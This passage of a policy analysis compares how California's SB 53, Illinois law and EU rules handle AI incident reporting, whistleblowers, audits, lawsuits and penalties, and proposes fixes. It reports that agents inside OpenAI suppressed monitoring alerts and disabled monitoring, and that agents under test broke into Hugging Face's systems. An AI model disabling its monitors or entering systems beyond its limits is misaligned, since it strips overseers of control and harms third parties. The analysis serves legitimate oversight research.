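*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to SB 53's deception category, but an agent that switches off a monitor because it is in the way may not have deceived anyone. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

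The table applies the definitions to these two events and three imaginary ones, assuming that the EU's rules cover the model.

| Event | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test break into another company | No, according to the state | Yes under the Code if the breach is serious; under the Act only if it causes a listed harm |
| Internal agents disable their own monitoring | Only if they deceive the developer and show a greater catastrophic risk | Probably not under the Act until harm follows |
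| An agent copies patients' records from a health service | No, because nobody is injured | Probably, as a breach of data protection rules |
| A thief copies a dangerous model's weights | Not until someone is injured or killed | Yes under the Code |
| Benefits officials stop checking their software | No | Only if it leads to a breach of someone's rights |

California could close most of these gaps by making the loss of control itself the trigger:

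> A developer must report within 72 hours any event in which a frontier model exceeds the limits set for it and enters another system, disables a safeguard or conceals what it has done, whether or not anyone is harmed.

Requiring companies to report each loss of control over an agent would probably not overwhelm the state. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. One official could read 80 reports in a few weeks. The number might grow as companies use more agents, and the regulator would then need the power to exempt minor events.

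### Whistleblowers

Ruth learned about the skipped test only because an employee leaked a memo to a newspaper. California's whistleblower laws protect people who report to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but they do not specifically protect someone who goes to the press.

The employee would have been safer telling the attorney general. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans, so if the plan included the test, skipping it broke the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that any employee with reasonable cause to believe that an employer has broken the law can report it and claim protection.

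If the plan did not include the test, the employee could report only the danger itself. SB 53 protects such reports by "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could cover either anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide which.

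| Who finds the problem | Reports that the company broke SB 53 | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the safety team | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer on another team | Protected | Unclear |
| Contractor or outside tester | Not protected | Not protected |

Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap, since AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. An earlier version of the bill protected them, but late amendments removed that protection. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

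The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and arise from a catastrophic risk. If an employee expects an accident to kill 49 people and injure nobody else, the danger falls below SB 53's casualty threshold. New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger to a single person. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot calculate how many people a new kind of risk might kill.

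SB 53 is stronger on internal reporting. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and normally share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Directors who have received a warning will find it harder to claim after an accident that they knew nothing. But a covered employee who uses the channel in good faith can still lack protection if someone reveals their name, because the ban on retaliation also requires "reasonable cause".

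A company that punishes a whistleblower faces a state penalty of only $10,000, but the whistleblower's lawsuit may deter it more. Once a covered employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

EU whistleblower rules protect contractors, and since August 2026 they have covered reports of AI Act breaches. They also protect people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. The person who leaked the memo might have been better protected in Dublin than in San Francisco, provided that skipping the test broke an EU rule.

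Protecting whistleblowers does not guarantee that anyone will act on their reports. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a developer change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when the developer has not broken the law. Gradual loss of human control is even harder to address, because a caseworker who tells the state that nobody reads the files any more may not be reporting anything illegal. A legislature could protect public employees who report that human review has become a formality, and require an auditor to investigate their reports.

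### Watchdogs and expert panels

Campaign groups can detect some breaches without inside information. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI had promised in its published framework to rate each new model on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for three releases between June and September.

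OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under a separate internal framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control. The group could make this comparison without anyone having been harmed, and anyone with the same documents can repeat it. But the group cannot take the case to court under SB 53. It could also find a broken promise only because OpenAI had made one. If authorities punish broken promises but never set minimum standards, cautious lawyers will advise developers to promise less.

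The EU has given a similar role to experts. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent specialists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, even if there is no victim or complaint. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. After an alert, the office may investigate but does not have to. Requiring it to publish its reasons for declining would give the panel more influence while leaving the decision to the office.

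### Outside audits

An auditor can examine records that a campaign group never sees. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Levi and colleagues, auditors must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor will assess the developer's internal controls, explain every departure from the law and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and publish a redacted version.

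An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement in the same round of amendments that removed protection for contractors.

Auditors have reason to overlook problems because the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Very few developers are large enough to need these audits, so a firm with two such clients could lose half of this business by writing one harsh report. Illinois could reduce this pressure by having the regulator choose the auditor and send the developer the bill.

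An annual audit suits a stable organisation better than an AI laboratory, where systems may change every week. Auditors could check what each internal model had permission to do on randomly chosen days from the past year. This would make it harder for a developer to pass by tightening permissions just before the audit.

### Who can take the case to court

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53 or the Illinois law. This avoids the standing problem that defeated Ruth, since a state enforcing its own laws in its own courts does not have to show that anyone was injured. But if the attorney general decides not to sue, nobody else can seek those penalties.

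In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, which he called "entirely foreseeable". He relied on two broad areas of state law, neither specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He also says OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make the company give up its profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards.

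Public nuisance law fits harms with no identifiable victim unusually well. In California it covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and a private person can sue only if the nuisance has injured them in a special way. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes. The local governments that sued did not have to show which company's paint was in which house.

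The weakness of nuisance law is its vagueness. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. A judge in OpenAI's case could read nuisance law as narrowly as that court did or more broadly, and might also find that a risk of future hacking is less concrete than poisonous paint on a child's wall. A statute that specifies the forbidden conduct would give both sides more certainty.

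Compensation would not fit a case like Ruth's, even if a court agreed to hear it. She has lost nothing, so the correct award is zero, however reckless the developer was. Hugging Face could claim the cost of repairing its systems, but that cost depends partly on luck, since the same carelessness could have led the agents into a hospital's systems. Unlike compensation, a penalty can reflect how badly the developer behaved and how much danger it created.

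A legislature could also let private citizens sue for penalties, though California's experience suggests some caution. Until 2004, anyone could sue on the public's behalf under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and some lawyers brought such suits to extract settlements from garages and restaurants over trivial breaches. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property.

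A safer model might be the US False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that such plaintiffs have standing because the government has in effect given them part of its claim. The government can take over a case or ask the court to dismiss it, which helps control abuse. An AI version would reward employees who know about breaches. However, 30 percent of SB 53's maximum penalty is only $300,000, which may not be enough to make someone risk a well-paid job.

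### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping a test and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. A fine would deter a purely profit-minded company only if it exceeded $10 million, since a fifth of $10 million is $2 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is at most $200,000, and the company comes out at least $1.8 million ahead on average. Even if it were certain to get caught, it would still come out at least $1 million ahead.

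SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million before the late amendments. That is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law's main duties begin, and the share shrinks as a company's revenue grows. European maximums mostly rise with revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues give the maximums for online platforms and for AI practices that the EU has banned. Breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have a lower maximum. The table shows each maximum in the currency its law uses.

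| Law | Maximum fine | With revenue of 500 million | With revenue of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 million (0.2%) | 1 million (0.005%) |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 3 million (0.6%) | 3 million (0.015%) |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 15 million | 600 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% of revenue | 30 million | 1.2 billion |
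| AI Act, banned practices | 7% of revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | 35 million | 1.4 billion |
| Online Safety Act | 10% of revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | 50 million | 2 billion |

Fixed minimum fines matter for laboratories that sell very little, because a fine of even 10 percent of their revenue would be close to nothing. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products could therefore fail to report a fatal accident without facing a penalty under SB 53.

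The size of a "per violation" penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If a judge counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, but if the judge counted a million misled customers, it would be $2.5 billion. A drafter can avoid this uncertainty by defining a violation, for example as each day on which a developer uses a model without the required test.

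Orders can change behaviour faster than fines. After one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise lost its state permits and recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty but gives no specific power to stop a model. The EU's AI Office can do more, because the Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model.

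### When the authority lacks information, staff or independence

A public enforcer can protect millions of people with one case, before any of them gets hurt, and can demand documents that no private claimant would see. Much of this advantage disappears if the company does not cooperate. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Smalley quotes the state's complaint as saying that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims, but the dispute shows why a regulator also needs the power to inspect computer logs on site and to fine a company for every day it withholds them.

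Authorities can make up for some of this weakness by working together. Fifteen states have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. SB 53, by contrast, stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so local regulators cannot fill gaps the state leaves.

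Staffing is a problem too. California's Office of Emergency Services also has to prepare for earthquakes and wildfires, and LawAI thinks both the office and the attorney general need access to more specialised expertise. Illinois can charge large developers the cost of administering its law, so the work does not depend entirely on the state budget. But those companies will then know exactly how much their regulator costs them and may lobby to keep it small.

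A regulator may also come to share the industry's point of view, which political scientists call *regulatory capture*. This can happen without bribery, because the people who understand frontier AI move between the same few employers. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest that anyone has acted improperly, and the state would struggle to supervise AI companies without hiring people who understand them. But they strengthen the case for publishing decisions and for making officials wait before they join a company they have supervised.

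Publishing decisions helps only if someone can challenge them. Under a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, American courts usually refuse to review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people who complain to a data protection authority can go to court if it ignores them for three months. An AI law could give approved organisations the same right, and let a judge order the regulator to consider a complaint properly without telling it what to decide. Ruth could then take her memo to such an organisation, and the regulator would have to give a reasoned answer.

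Public enforcement is least reliable when the government itself causes the harm. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and each EU country decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities. An attorney general may also hesitate to sue a benefits office run by political allies.

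Individual rights remain important here because a claimant does not need the government's permission to go to court. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the rules behind SyRI, a system that combined government data to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Residents of the areas it searched could not know whether it had examined them, and the regulator that should have objected was part of the state that ran the system. Civil society groups brought the case, and the court held that the system violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked.
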